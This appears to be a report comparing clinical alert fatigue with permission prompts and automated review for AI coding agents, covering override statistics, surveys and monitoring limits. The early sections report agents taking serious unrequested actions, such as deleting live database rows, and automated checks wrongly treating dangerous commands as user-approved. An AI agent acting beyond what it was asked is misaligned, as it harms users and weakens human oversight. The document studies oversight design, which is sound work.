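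Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7. Deleting rows from a live database is one example. The model classified 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic reports that the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how common serious harm is in either mode. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 in each group contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode would look much safer even though the true rates were identical. Auto-mode sessions could be flagged more often if dangerous commands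 that auto mode blocks still cause the safety systems to flag the session.

Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed this advice would have used manual approval for their riskiest work, where an error is more likely to reach a live database. But auto-mode sessions may run longer and give more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

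Under "manual approval", a standing rule could have let the harmful command run without anyone being prompted to approve it. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may reflect the danger of standing rules rather than the quality of human review.

The AI grader may have missed some harm in auto mode. Anthropic examined dangerous commands that an earlier version of its automated check had allowed. The check had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the command as one the user had agreed to. A grader with the same weakness would count such harm as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%.

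In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as emails and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

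The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. Based on the published differences, the rate was about 60% with individual approval and 54% with automated review. The gap between the last two could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that automated review is generally safer than asking people.

People in Yan's experiment who set rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, yet they allowed more unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead at the time. Fatigue from too many prompts can't easily explain the difference. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, although the experiment didn't test that. Eighteen actions are too few to show what happens after months of daily prompts.

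### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

Three developers of coding agents have cited user fatigue as a reason to ask for permission less often. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) says that Cursor's users stop inspecting approval requests carefully as the requests accumulate, especially when running several agents at once. Cursor's agents stopped 40% less often in a sandbox. Cursor gave much the same reason for introducing automatic review in June 2026. Trębacz and colleagues list fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons why Codex's users approve commands they don't fully understand. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI, which develops Codex, published human approval rates to support these claims, so Anthropic's figures have no close counterpart.

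OpenAI's figures show that few prompts remain after such a change. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents used by its own staff, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have required approval under the old system. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

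If users approved 2 of those 3 difficult requests, their approval rate would be 67%, but this could not be fairly compared with a rate for 720 mostly routine requests.

The remaining prompts may deserve more attention. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and all 10 are among 720 ordinary prompts, 1.4% of those prompts need a refusal. In Anthropic's March tests, its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of dangerous ones, though the 83% comes from only 52 cases. At those rates, it would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so about 17% of its blocks would be correct.

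Claude Code usually tries another approach after a block, and returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A user who has to decide about a blocked action is in much the same position as a doctor facing a hospital alert, because both must override a software warning to carry on. If only 17% of the warnings are right, users may learn to dismiss them, as many students did in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues when most alarms were false.

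## What users say about fatigue

Logs and experiments record what people do, but not how tired they feel, so researchers have to ask people about fatigue. A doctor who reads every alert may end the shift exhausted with the same override rate as before, and a doctor who closes every alert unread may feel fine.

### Interviews with junior doctors

A researcher interviewed 20 junior doctors from 10 Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, published in February 2026. Nine were in their first year after medical school, six were in their second, and five were more experienced. The interviews lasted about half an hour and covered how alert fatigue felt, what caused it and what harm it did. The research team then sorted the answers into themes.

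Many of the doctors had read an alert properly the first time and later recognised it by its title, colour or layout. One said they knew a familiar alert wasn't relevant, but "the next day you would have forgotten which drugs are even mentioned". Another described identifying the type of alert and cancelling it, and called the process "so mindless".

Some doctors felt anxious about alerts at first and then became desensitised to them. Others found alerts tiring because they took so much effort to interpret. The researchers count both experiences as alert fatigue, along with failing to notice an alert. But only the effort of interpreting alerts consistently felt like fatigue to the doctors. Those who relied on quick recognition often thought it efficient and did not feel fatigued.

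Some doctors at first worked hard to understand alerts but eventually dismissed them to save effort. The researchers suggest that quick dismissal may even protect doctors from burnout. If so, doctors could report less fatigue just as they stop reading the alerts, and a hospital that relied on a fatigue survey would wrongly think the problem was improving.

A change of role or an error sometimes broke the habit, but it tended to return. One doctor described growing complacent again after a long time without anything going wrong. This could be desensitisation, but it could also be learning, because a doctor who sees no further errors may conclude that the alerts matter little.

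The doctors also disagreed with some simple explanations of fatigue. They minded a large number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived together. They said fatigue was worse at the end of a shift, which falling vigilance could explain, but also at the start, when they knew too little about their patients to respond well.

New doctors also learned from watching colleagues click through alerts, so even a comparison with newcomers could understate the effect of exposure.

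Interviews with twenty volunteers can show how experiences vary, but not how common each one is. The interviewer already knew three of the volunteers, and people with strong feelings about alerts may have been more likely to take part.

### What observers saw on ward rounds

Melissa Baysari, who worked on the interviews, had studied the problem for well over a decade. For *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) followed 14 hospital teams with 46 doctors and interviewed 16 of the prescribers. The group later reported in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) that about half of the drug orders had triggered an alert, and that the doctors had overridden most alerts and rarely read them.

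Senior doctors made most of the decisions on these rounds but seldom used the computer, so their juniors got the alerts. A junior doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug may be deferring to the senior colleague who just chose it, rather than acting out of fatigue or habit. One doctor interviewed for the 2026 study gave this reason for clicking through: "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it".

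Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, proposed that overriding alerts becomes a habit, triggered by cues in the doctor's surroundings with little conscious intention. Wang and colleagues designed their study of catheter alerts in Singapore partly to test this idea. If it is right, doctors may not be able to describe their own overrides accurately. An observer can see that a doctor didn't pause to read an alert, but not whether the doctor already knew what it said.

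The 2020 experiment shows why someone can look at an alert only briefly without being careless. The researchers asked 127 university students to enter 60 drug orders on a hospital prescribing system. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. Every student then entered 20 more orders and received the same 10 alerts.

| Alerts in the first 60 orders | Median time on each later alert | Later alerts handled correctly |
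|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen the most alerts spent about a third less time on each later one than those who had seen the fewest, but were about as accurate. Half of the later alerts pointed to a real error, so a student who overrode them all would have scored 50%. The faster students must have taken in at least some of the content. They had also dealt with about 48 alerts by then, compared with about 6 in the slowest group, and may have become quicker at finding the relevant information.

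The researchers did not ask the students whether they felt tired. The students also knew little about medicine and had never used such a system, so the results are weak evidence about doctors who have seen the same alerts for years.

### Annoyed users who still read

People can resent recommendations and still consider them. In *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) surveyed doctors at a Sydney hospital four years after it introduced drug alerts. Thirty of the 33 who answered the question thought there were too many alerts. Yet nine doctors said they always read them, and four said they often did.

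Only three doctors in the survey were content with the number of alerts, so if the same 33 doctors answered both questions, at least 10 of the 13 who frequently read alerts also thought there were too many. A doctor's complaint about alerts is therefore weak evidence that the doctor ignores them. Only 36 of the hospital's 1,066 doctors replied, so the survey can't show how common it is for doctors to read alerts frequently and still think there are too many.

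*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use AI agents for software work and a survey of 115 others. One interviewee paid attention to each permission request before deciding and called this "exhausting". Another clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely. Measuring only tiredness might have identified the careful user as the problem, rather than the one who clicked through.

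Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because people may not notice or admit the change.

The figure for careful reading may be too high for the same reason. In Anthropic's planted-error test, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The testers were a different group from the people who reported reading carefully, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding what it does. Still, the gap is large enough that an organisation shouldn't treat people's reports of careful reading as proof that they would catch a bad request.

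In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their work with coding agents. Most (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers gave both answers. An agent can shorten a developer's job by taking over hours of typing, but also make the job more tiring.

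Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tiredness may lead people to approve such code, or difficult code may be both tiring to supervise and hard to understand. Wu and colleagues list the first explanation as a hypothesis for future research.

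Another problem with online surveys about AI is that AI can now fill them in. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They removed many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast, and one because an answer in it began "A strong survey response would be:".

### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), an article in Harvard Business Review, reports on a larger survey that looked beyond programming. It covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The team came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside.

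The survey asked whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said yes. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that the share ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing.

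To answer this question, people have to judge what caused their fatigue as well as report it. A worker who is drained after using AI to meet a deadline has to decide whether to blame the AI or the deadline. Because the question says "ever", one bad afternoon also counts the same as daily exhaustion. A more neutral survey would use separate questions about how tired people were and how they used AI, and researchers would then compare the answers.

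According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. High oversight included reading and interpreting AI-written text, so the figures are more relevant to reviewing long outputs than to approving dozens of short prompts.

Percentages like these are also hard to interpret because fatigue ratings have no natural zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2.5 to 2.8 is 12%. If the researchers numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 1.5 to 1.8, or 20%.

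People who reported brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors. Of this group, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of other workers. Nobody checked the errors independently, and people who feel foggy may remember more of their errors. People who already want to leave may also find every part of the job more tiring, including using AI.

The 9-point gap in intention to quit is also imprecise. Even if all 1,488 workers used AI, only about 208 of them reported brain fry, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

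BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. It could benefit from describing a serious problem that good management can solve. The article recommends limiting how many agents one person oversees, and Bedard told Rogelberg that companies should redesign roles and train staff. The researchers also reported results that favour AI, such as 15% lower burnout scores among people who used it to replace repetitive tasks. BCG's interest is a good reason to repeat the survey independently, but the wording of the main question is a more specific weakness.

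### Different meanings of "AI fatigue"

Researchers have begun to use "AI fatigue" as loosely as others use "alert fatigue". *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, takes the term from online commentary and uses it to mean much the same as cognitive overload, the strain of evaluating and refining AI suggestions. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), overload is only one dimension of AI fatigue. The study placed 310 participants in the overload category because they reported strain from processing AI output or repeatedly checking it.

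Ancker and colleagues tried to test whether overload causes fatigue with hospital alerts, which a study can't do if it counts overload as fatigue. Participants may not use the word "fatigue" in any of these ways. One of the Australian doctors said that the hospital's alerts were too ineffective to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A researcher looking at that doctor's dismissals might have concluded that the doctor was fatigued.

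### How workload questionnaires work

Standard questionnaires avoid some of this confusion because their questions cover specific parts of the experience. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, people rate a task they have just done on six scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number means a heavier load, so 0 on the performance scale means a perfect result.

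In the original version, people also compare the six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight, *w*. If *r* is the rating on that scale, the overall score is:

workload = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>6</sub>*r*<sub>6</sub>) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a simple average. Either way, the total can hide the difference between someone who reads every alert and someone who rushes through them:

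| Scale | Doctor who reads every alert | Doctor who rushes through |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 80 |
| Poor performance | 20 | 60 |
| Effort | 80 | 40 |
| Frustration | 60 | 90 |
| **Simple average** | **50** | **50** |

The separate ratings are more useful here than the average. The first doctor needs clearer or fewer alerts, while the second may need more time.

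Researchers often shorten or adapt the questionnaire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, used a five-point scale for questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" Participants had to answer after each task before starting the next, so they had little to remember. Wu and colleagues instead asked developers to think back over the past month or their most recent typical month.

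A workload score measures how demanding someone finds a task, which can differ from how tired they are. A doctor may find a difficult prescription demanding at nine in the morning without being tired, or feel exhausted by an easy one at midnight. To find out whether repeated recommendations wear people down, researchers would need to ask about both workload and fatigue several times.

### Matching reports to recorded responses

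The most useful evidence would connect each person's reported fatigue with their recorded decisions. The Australian interviewers collected no usage data, and Wang and colleagues' records from Singapore contain response times but no reports of how the physicians felt. Wu and colleagues compared developers' reports of strain with their reports of what they approved. Those answers could be correlated because some people tend to criticise themselves or to agree with whatever a survey suggests.

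Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment came closer because it measured both reported burden and actual acceptance of advice, but it was far too short to show how fatigue builds over months of use.

Self-reports alone can't fill this gap, because people can't report an alert they failed to notice. They may also believe they considered an alert that they dismissed automatically. Many of the Australian doctors thought they could recognise alerts quickly and accurately, but nobody had checked how often they were wrong.

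A hospital could ask doctors at the end of randomly chosen shifts how tired they were and how much effort the alerts had taken, then match their answers to the alert log. Comparing each doctor's tiring shifts with their easier ones would remove the effect of fixed differences between doctors, such as personality and seniority. The hospital would also have to account for workload, which can cause both tiredness and hurried decisions. Doctors would have to trust that their manager would never see their individual answers, or the most exhausted might be the least willing to report it.

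## Expert review of overridden alerts

Knowing whether a doctor felt exhausted doesn't establish whether they were right to dismiss an alert. To find out which overrides were mistakes, researchers ask clinicians to read the patient's record and judge each override against written criteria. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden medication alerts in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The overall share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

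One of those studies took place in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Its method was typical:

1. After a six-month pilot, the researchers chose specific alerts that were frequent and clinically important.
2. They collected 2,448 overrides of these alerts between July 2016 and April 2017.
3. A group from several clinical professions wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier research and experience.
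4. Two pharmacists judged every override independently. They discussed their disagreements, and a physician settled any that remained.

The pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate and 18.4% inappropriate.

### Agreement, hindsight and missing information

Reviewers usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues found kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, far above the 0.28 for doctors' responses in the Seoul study described earlier. The Boston pharmacists agreed on 92.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. Those two figures don't fit a simple yes-or-no judgement. If both pharmacists approved about 82% of overrides, they would agree 70% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be about 0.74, which is still respectable. The published value may cover a more detailed choice, such as which criterion applied.

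However, two pharmacists who apply the same overly strict rule will agree and both be wrong. Criteria can also be too lenient. Many doctors in the Boston study gave "will monitor" as their reason for an override, which is a good reason if they then monitor the patient. But a doctor can pick it just to close the window, so reviewers need to check whether a blood test or heart tracing followed. The Boston researchers suggest that choosing "will monitor" should lead directly to an order for the relevant test.

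Hindsight can also distort the verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the patient later collapsed may condemn a decision that would have seemed reasonable at the time. The Boston team guarded against a related problem by not telling the reviewers who assessed harm whether the pharmacists had approved the override. A hospital could also hide later events from the people who judge the decision.

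Records are also incomplete. A doctor may have asked the patient about an old allergic reaction and written nothing down. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an interaction alert but still act on it later, by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an electrocardiogram. A reviewer who looks only at the original order would wrongly conclude that the alert had no effect.

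### Choosing which overrides to review

Hospitals record far more overrides than experts can read, so the result depends on the sample. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, 2% of them inappropriate, and 1,000 overrides of kidney alerts, 80% of them inappropriate. If reviewers read 100 of each, they will find 82 inappropriate overrides out of 200, or 41%. But the true share for the hospital is 980 out of 10,000, or 9.8%. To correct for this, the hospital has to weight each type by its share of all overrides:

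overall share inappropriate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *w* is a type's share of all overrides and *q* is the share of that type's overrides that are inappropriate.

Some samples can't be corrected in this way. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. These clinicians may have been unusually careless or received unusually poor alerts, so the figure is weak evidence of how often their colleagues' overrides were appropriate.

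Small samples also produce extreme results. Poly and colleagues list one study in which no overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate, but that study reviewed only 15 of them. Clinicians had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason for all 15, so the sample contained only cases in which they thought the software was wrong.

### Nanji and colleagues' inpatient study

Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, in a study that AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of overrides were appropriate and 40% were not, with very large differences between types:

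| What the alert was about | Overrides judged inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 2.0% |
| Patient allergy | 3.5% |
| Switching to a drug on the hospital's approved list | 17.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 38.0% |
| Different drug because of the patient's age | 73.6% |
| Different drug because of poor kidney function | 97.8% |

The 73.3% override rate and the 40% of overrides judged inappropriate cover different alerts, so their product, 29%, is not the share of alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. The 73.3% covers three types of alert, and at least 62% of overrides were appropriate for each type. The 60% average for appropriate overrides must therefore include some of the other types.

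The headline of Livernois's news report, *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, contains a worse mistake. Nanji and colleagues wrote that certain categories of override were inappropriate more than 75% of the time, but the headline applies this figure to all overrides and treats every inappropriate override as harmful. The Boston intensive care study later found that most inappropriate overrides don't lead to a detectable injury.

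### A national estimate

In *The national cost of adverse drug events*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how often inappropriate overrides harm hospital patients across the United States. They started with about 1.6 million medication orders for 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They scaled these orders up to the country's 29.7 million adult inpatient discharges in 2014 and took other inputs from the medical literature.

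The basic model used by Slight and colleagues produced 78.8 million alerts. Clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million of these, according to Wang and colleagues, who cite the estimate in their study of habit. About 5.5 million of the dismissals, or roughly one in ten, were inappropriate. Slight and colleagues estimated that the inappropriate dismissals led to 196,600 adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines), which cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion to treat.

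Using Nanji and colleagues' figure of 40% would instead give about 23 million inappropriate overrides. A different mix of alerts could explain much of this gap, as in the example with duplicate-drug and kidney alerts. Still, the national estimate comes from a model, and a plausible change to one input could multiply it by four.

The total number of alerts is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one hospital. The model implies about 7 alerts per 100 orders, but at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, 25.6% of orders triggered at least one alert, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). At Brigham and Women's itself, alerts increased about fivefold after a software change in 2015.

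Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours responding to the alerts, or about eight seconds per alert. They valued this time at $16.9 million, about 2% of their lowest estimate for the cost of the injuries. If these figures are even roughly right, a hospital should care much more about which alerts its doctors miss than about the time they spend responding.

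### Why the shares differ between settings

Part of the difference comes from how closely staff can watch the patient. A hospital can repeat a blood test every morning, so a doctor can often justify a risky combination of drugs by monitoring its effects. A patient at home may not have another test for months. In Nanji and colleagues' inpatient study, 62% of interaction overrides were appropriate, but Poly and colleagues report only 12% for the team's outpatient study. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that 53% of all outpatient overrides were appropriate.

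The quality of the alerts can make an even larger difference. In an earlier study of intensive care at Brigham and Women's, covering 2009 to 2011, clinicians overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 73% of those overrides inappropriate. The hospital had spent years making these alerts as specific as possible, but it then moved to commercial software. In the 2016–17 study, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, but the pharmacists judged only 12.5% of the overrides they reviewed to be inappropriate.

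Doctors had probably not become better at judging kidney alerts. About half of the later overrides were of kidney alerts about electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had no such alerts, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant. Doctors are right to override useless alerts, so adding more of them can lower the share of overrides that are inappropriate.

EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a newly installed system in which clinicians overrode every kidney alert. Reviewers examined a sample of the alerts that recommended a different dose. They judged that 12.5% had fired appropriately and that 90.5% of the overrides were appropriate, so, as in the Seoul sample, doctors who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about nine times out of ten.

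An override can be right even when the alert is correct. In the same figures, 12.5% of alerts fired appropriately but only 9.5% of overrides were inappropriate, so in at least 3% of cases the alert had a sound basis and the doctor was still right to override it. The doctor might have kept the dose for a good reason that the software couldn't take into account.

### Harm after an override

The Boston intensive care study also examined whether patients were harmed. In 1,636 of the 2,448 cases, the patient received the drug that had triggered the alert. Researchers searched these patients' records for injuries related to the alert. Two reviewers then decided whether an adverse drug event had occurred and how serious it was.

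They found 56 events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. The published 95% confidence interval, 4.63 to 7.71, is too narrow for so few events. Even with the events split equally between the two groups, it would run from roughly 3.6 to 10.4, though the difference is still much too large to be due to chance.

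But most of the harm apparently followed appropriate overrides. The two published rates are consistent with a total of 56 events only if about 80 of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, which would mean that about 13 events followed inappropriate overrides and 43 followed appropriate ones. Doctors would then have prevented at most about a quarter of the events by heeding every alert the reviewers thought they should have heeded.

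It's also unclear how many of the events the drugs caused. The reviewers judged only 4 of the 56 to be definitely drug-related, and the others could have had another cause, such as the patient's illness. At least 36 events involved a prolonged QT interval, a change on a heart tracing that can warn of a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted a QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event even if the patient had no symptoms.

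The QT interval creates a further problem because the criteria for judging overrides also included the patient's earlier reading. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate for a patient who starts at 490 milliseconds than for one who starts at 400, and the first patient is also more likely to pass 500 for reasons unrelated to the new drug. Overrides would then look more harmful than they were. The one life-threatening event involved a patient whose reading was already 535 on admission and who later had a cardiac arrest and died, but the reviewers did not consider the drug the definite cause.

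AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports that an earlier study in the same hospital's intensive care units found only seven adverse drug events, which were also more likely after mistaken overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* reports a much higher rate of 5.1 events per 100 overrides of interaction alerts. The studies provide reasonable evidence that reviewers can identify the riskier overrides, but they don't show how much harm a hospital would prevent by reducing those overrides.

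### Deciding which alerts to remove

The Boston study shows why a hospital that wants fewer alerts could be wrong to start by cutting those that doctors override most. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged inappropriate | Number inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 12.5% | 38 |
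| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 56.1% | 23 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 18.0% | 325 |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 16.6% | 46 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 21 | 85.7% | 18 |

Doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts almost equally often, but the dose overrides were more than four times as likely to be inappropriate. Many of the kidney alerts are good candidates for removal. The dose alerts seem to flag real problems that doctors dismiss, so the hospital should first try to make them clearer or more specific. This comparison is rough because the override rates cover all alerts of each type, while the reviewers assessed only a selection.

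The alerts about older patients had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but the lowest override rate. Doctors followed nearly all of these alerts, so removing them could do a lot of harm. By contrast, removing an alert that doctors always override changes few decisions in the short term, even if some of the overrides are inappropriate. The main loss is the chance to redesign the alert so that doctors heed it.

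The hospital therefore also needs to know how often doctors follow an alert and whether they are right to do so. Reviewing only overrides can't show whether doctors are right when they follow an alert. The Seoul panel could assess this because it also examined alerts not logged as overridden.

A single type of alert can include both useful and useless ones. In Boston, interaction alerts led to more inappropriate overrides than any other type, but every override of the alert for one pair of heart drugs, amiodarone and digoxin, was appropriate. Alerts about two blood thinners often appeared because a doctor was replacing one with the other, and the software treated this as prescribing both together. The best solution is to correct that rule rather than silence every interaction alert.

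### What happened when hospitals retired alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

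To see how doctors responded to each type, the researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert:

| Alert type | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. Suppose that before the change, as after it, doctors accepted 175 of 4,461 severe alerts. They would then have accepted 223 of the 14,756 intermediate alerts, or 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would by itself have raised the rate from 2.1% to 3.9%. The hospital couldn't check this because its earlier records did not distinguish between the two severities.

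The other rows are a better test of whether fewer interruptions made doctors more attentive, because the hospital did not change the rules for those alerts. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. This is some evidence against the idea that the number of alerts was the main problem. But doctors still saw an alert on about one order in six, and five months may be too short to undo years of habit.

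When a paediatric hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so the share of alerts they followed doubled from 7% to 14%. These rates don't show whether the pharmacists were right to follow a larger share of alerts.

Hospitals often find it hard to retire alerts. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their organisation considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of acceptance rates or patient outcomes. The hospital was reluctant to add new alerts but changed or retired few of the old ones. According to PSNet, software developers have also been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being held liable if a patient is harmed without a warning.

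Sometimes an alert appears at the wrong moment and needs repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires if the doctor starts verifying them before the pharmacist has finished their part. Doctors might reasonably dismiss it every time, although the check is useful.

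Hussain and colleagues reviewed alternative alert designs in 2019 and concluded that hospitals could reduce alert fatigue by improving interaction design and tailoring alerts to clinical roles. *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation of Medication Decision Support Systems* appears to cite this finding. Interaction design includes when an alert appears and whether it interrupts the doctor. Tailoring by role might have helped on the Australian ward rounds described earlier, where junior doctors received warnings about drugs that their senior colleagues had chosen. A hospital could send some of those warnings to the senior doctor or a pharmacist instead.

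## What override monitoring can and cannot reveal

Experts can read only a small share of the cases in which people at an organisation override a recommendation. The override rate is much easier to obtain because the software already logs every response. But two people with the same rate can differ greatly in how well they review recommendations.

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 100. One reads the cases and catches 80 of the errors, while the other overrides at random without reading any cases and catches about 10.

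| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 90 |
| Good recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 180 |

Without a reviewer, 100 decisions would be wrong. The careful reviewer reduces that number to 40, while the random reviewer raises it to 180. Yet both override 10% of recommendations, as a perfect reviewer would.

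Signal detection theory can distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one if each override is treated as a judgement that the recommendation is wrong. The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.85, compared with zero for the random reviewer. Benk and Miller argue for using such measures alongside accuracy and agreement with the AI. However, an organisation can calculate them only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

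### What an override rate can rule out

An organisation that knows only how often the recommendations are wrong can still calculate limits on how well its staff are doing. From here on, *r* is the override rate and *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

Reviewers can't catch more errors than they make overrides, or more errors than there are. The share of errors caught is therefore at most *r*/*p*, and never above 1. For the lower limit, imagine that as many overrides as possible fall on good recommendations. Good recommendations make up 1 − *p* of the total, so if *r* is larger than this, the remaining overrides must fall on errors. Together, these limits are:

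max(0, (*r* − 1 + *p*)/*p*) ≤ share of errors caught ≤ min(1, *r*/*p*)

The same reasoning limits the share of good recommendations that reviewers override:

max(0, (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ share of good recommendations overridden ≤ min(1, *r*/(1 − *p*))

| Override rate | Recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught | Good recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0% to 100% | 2% to 3% |
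| 3% | 10% | 0% to 30% | 0% to 3.3% |
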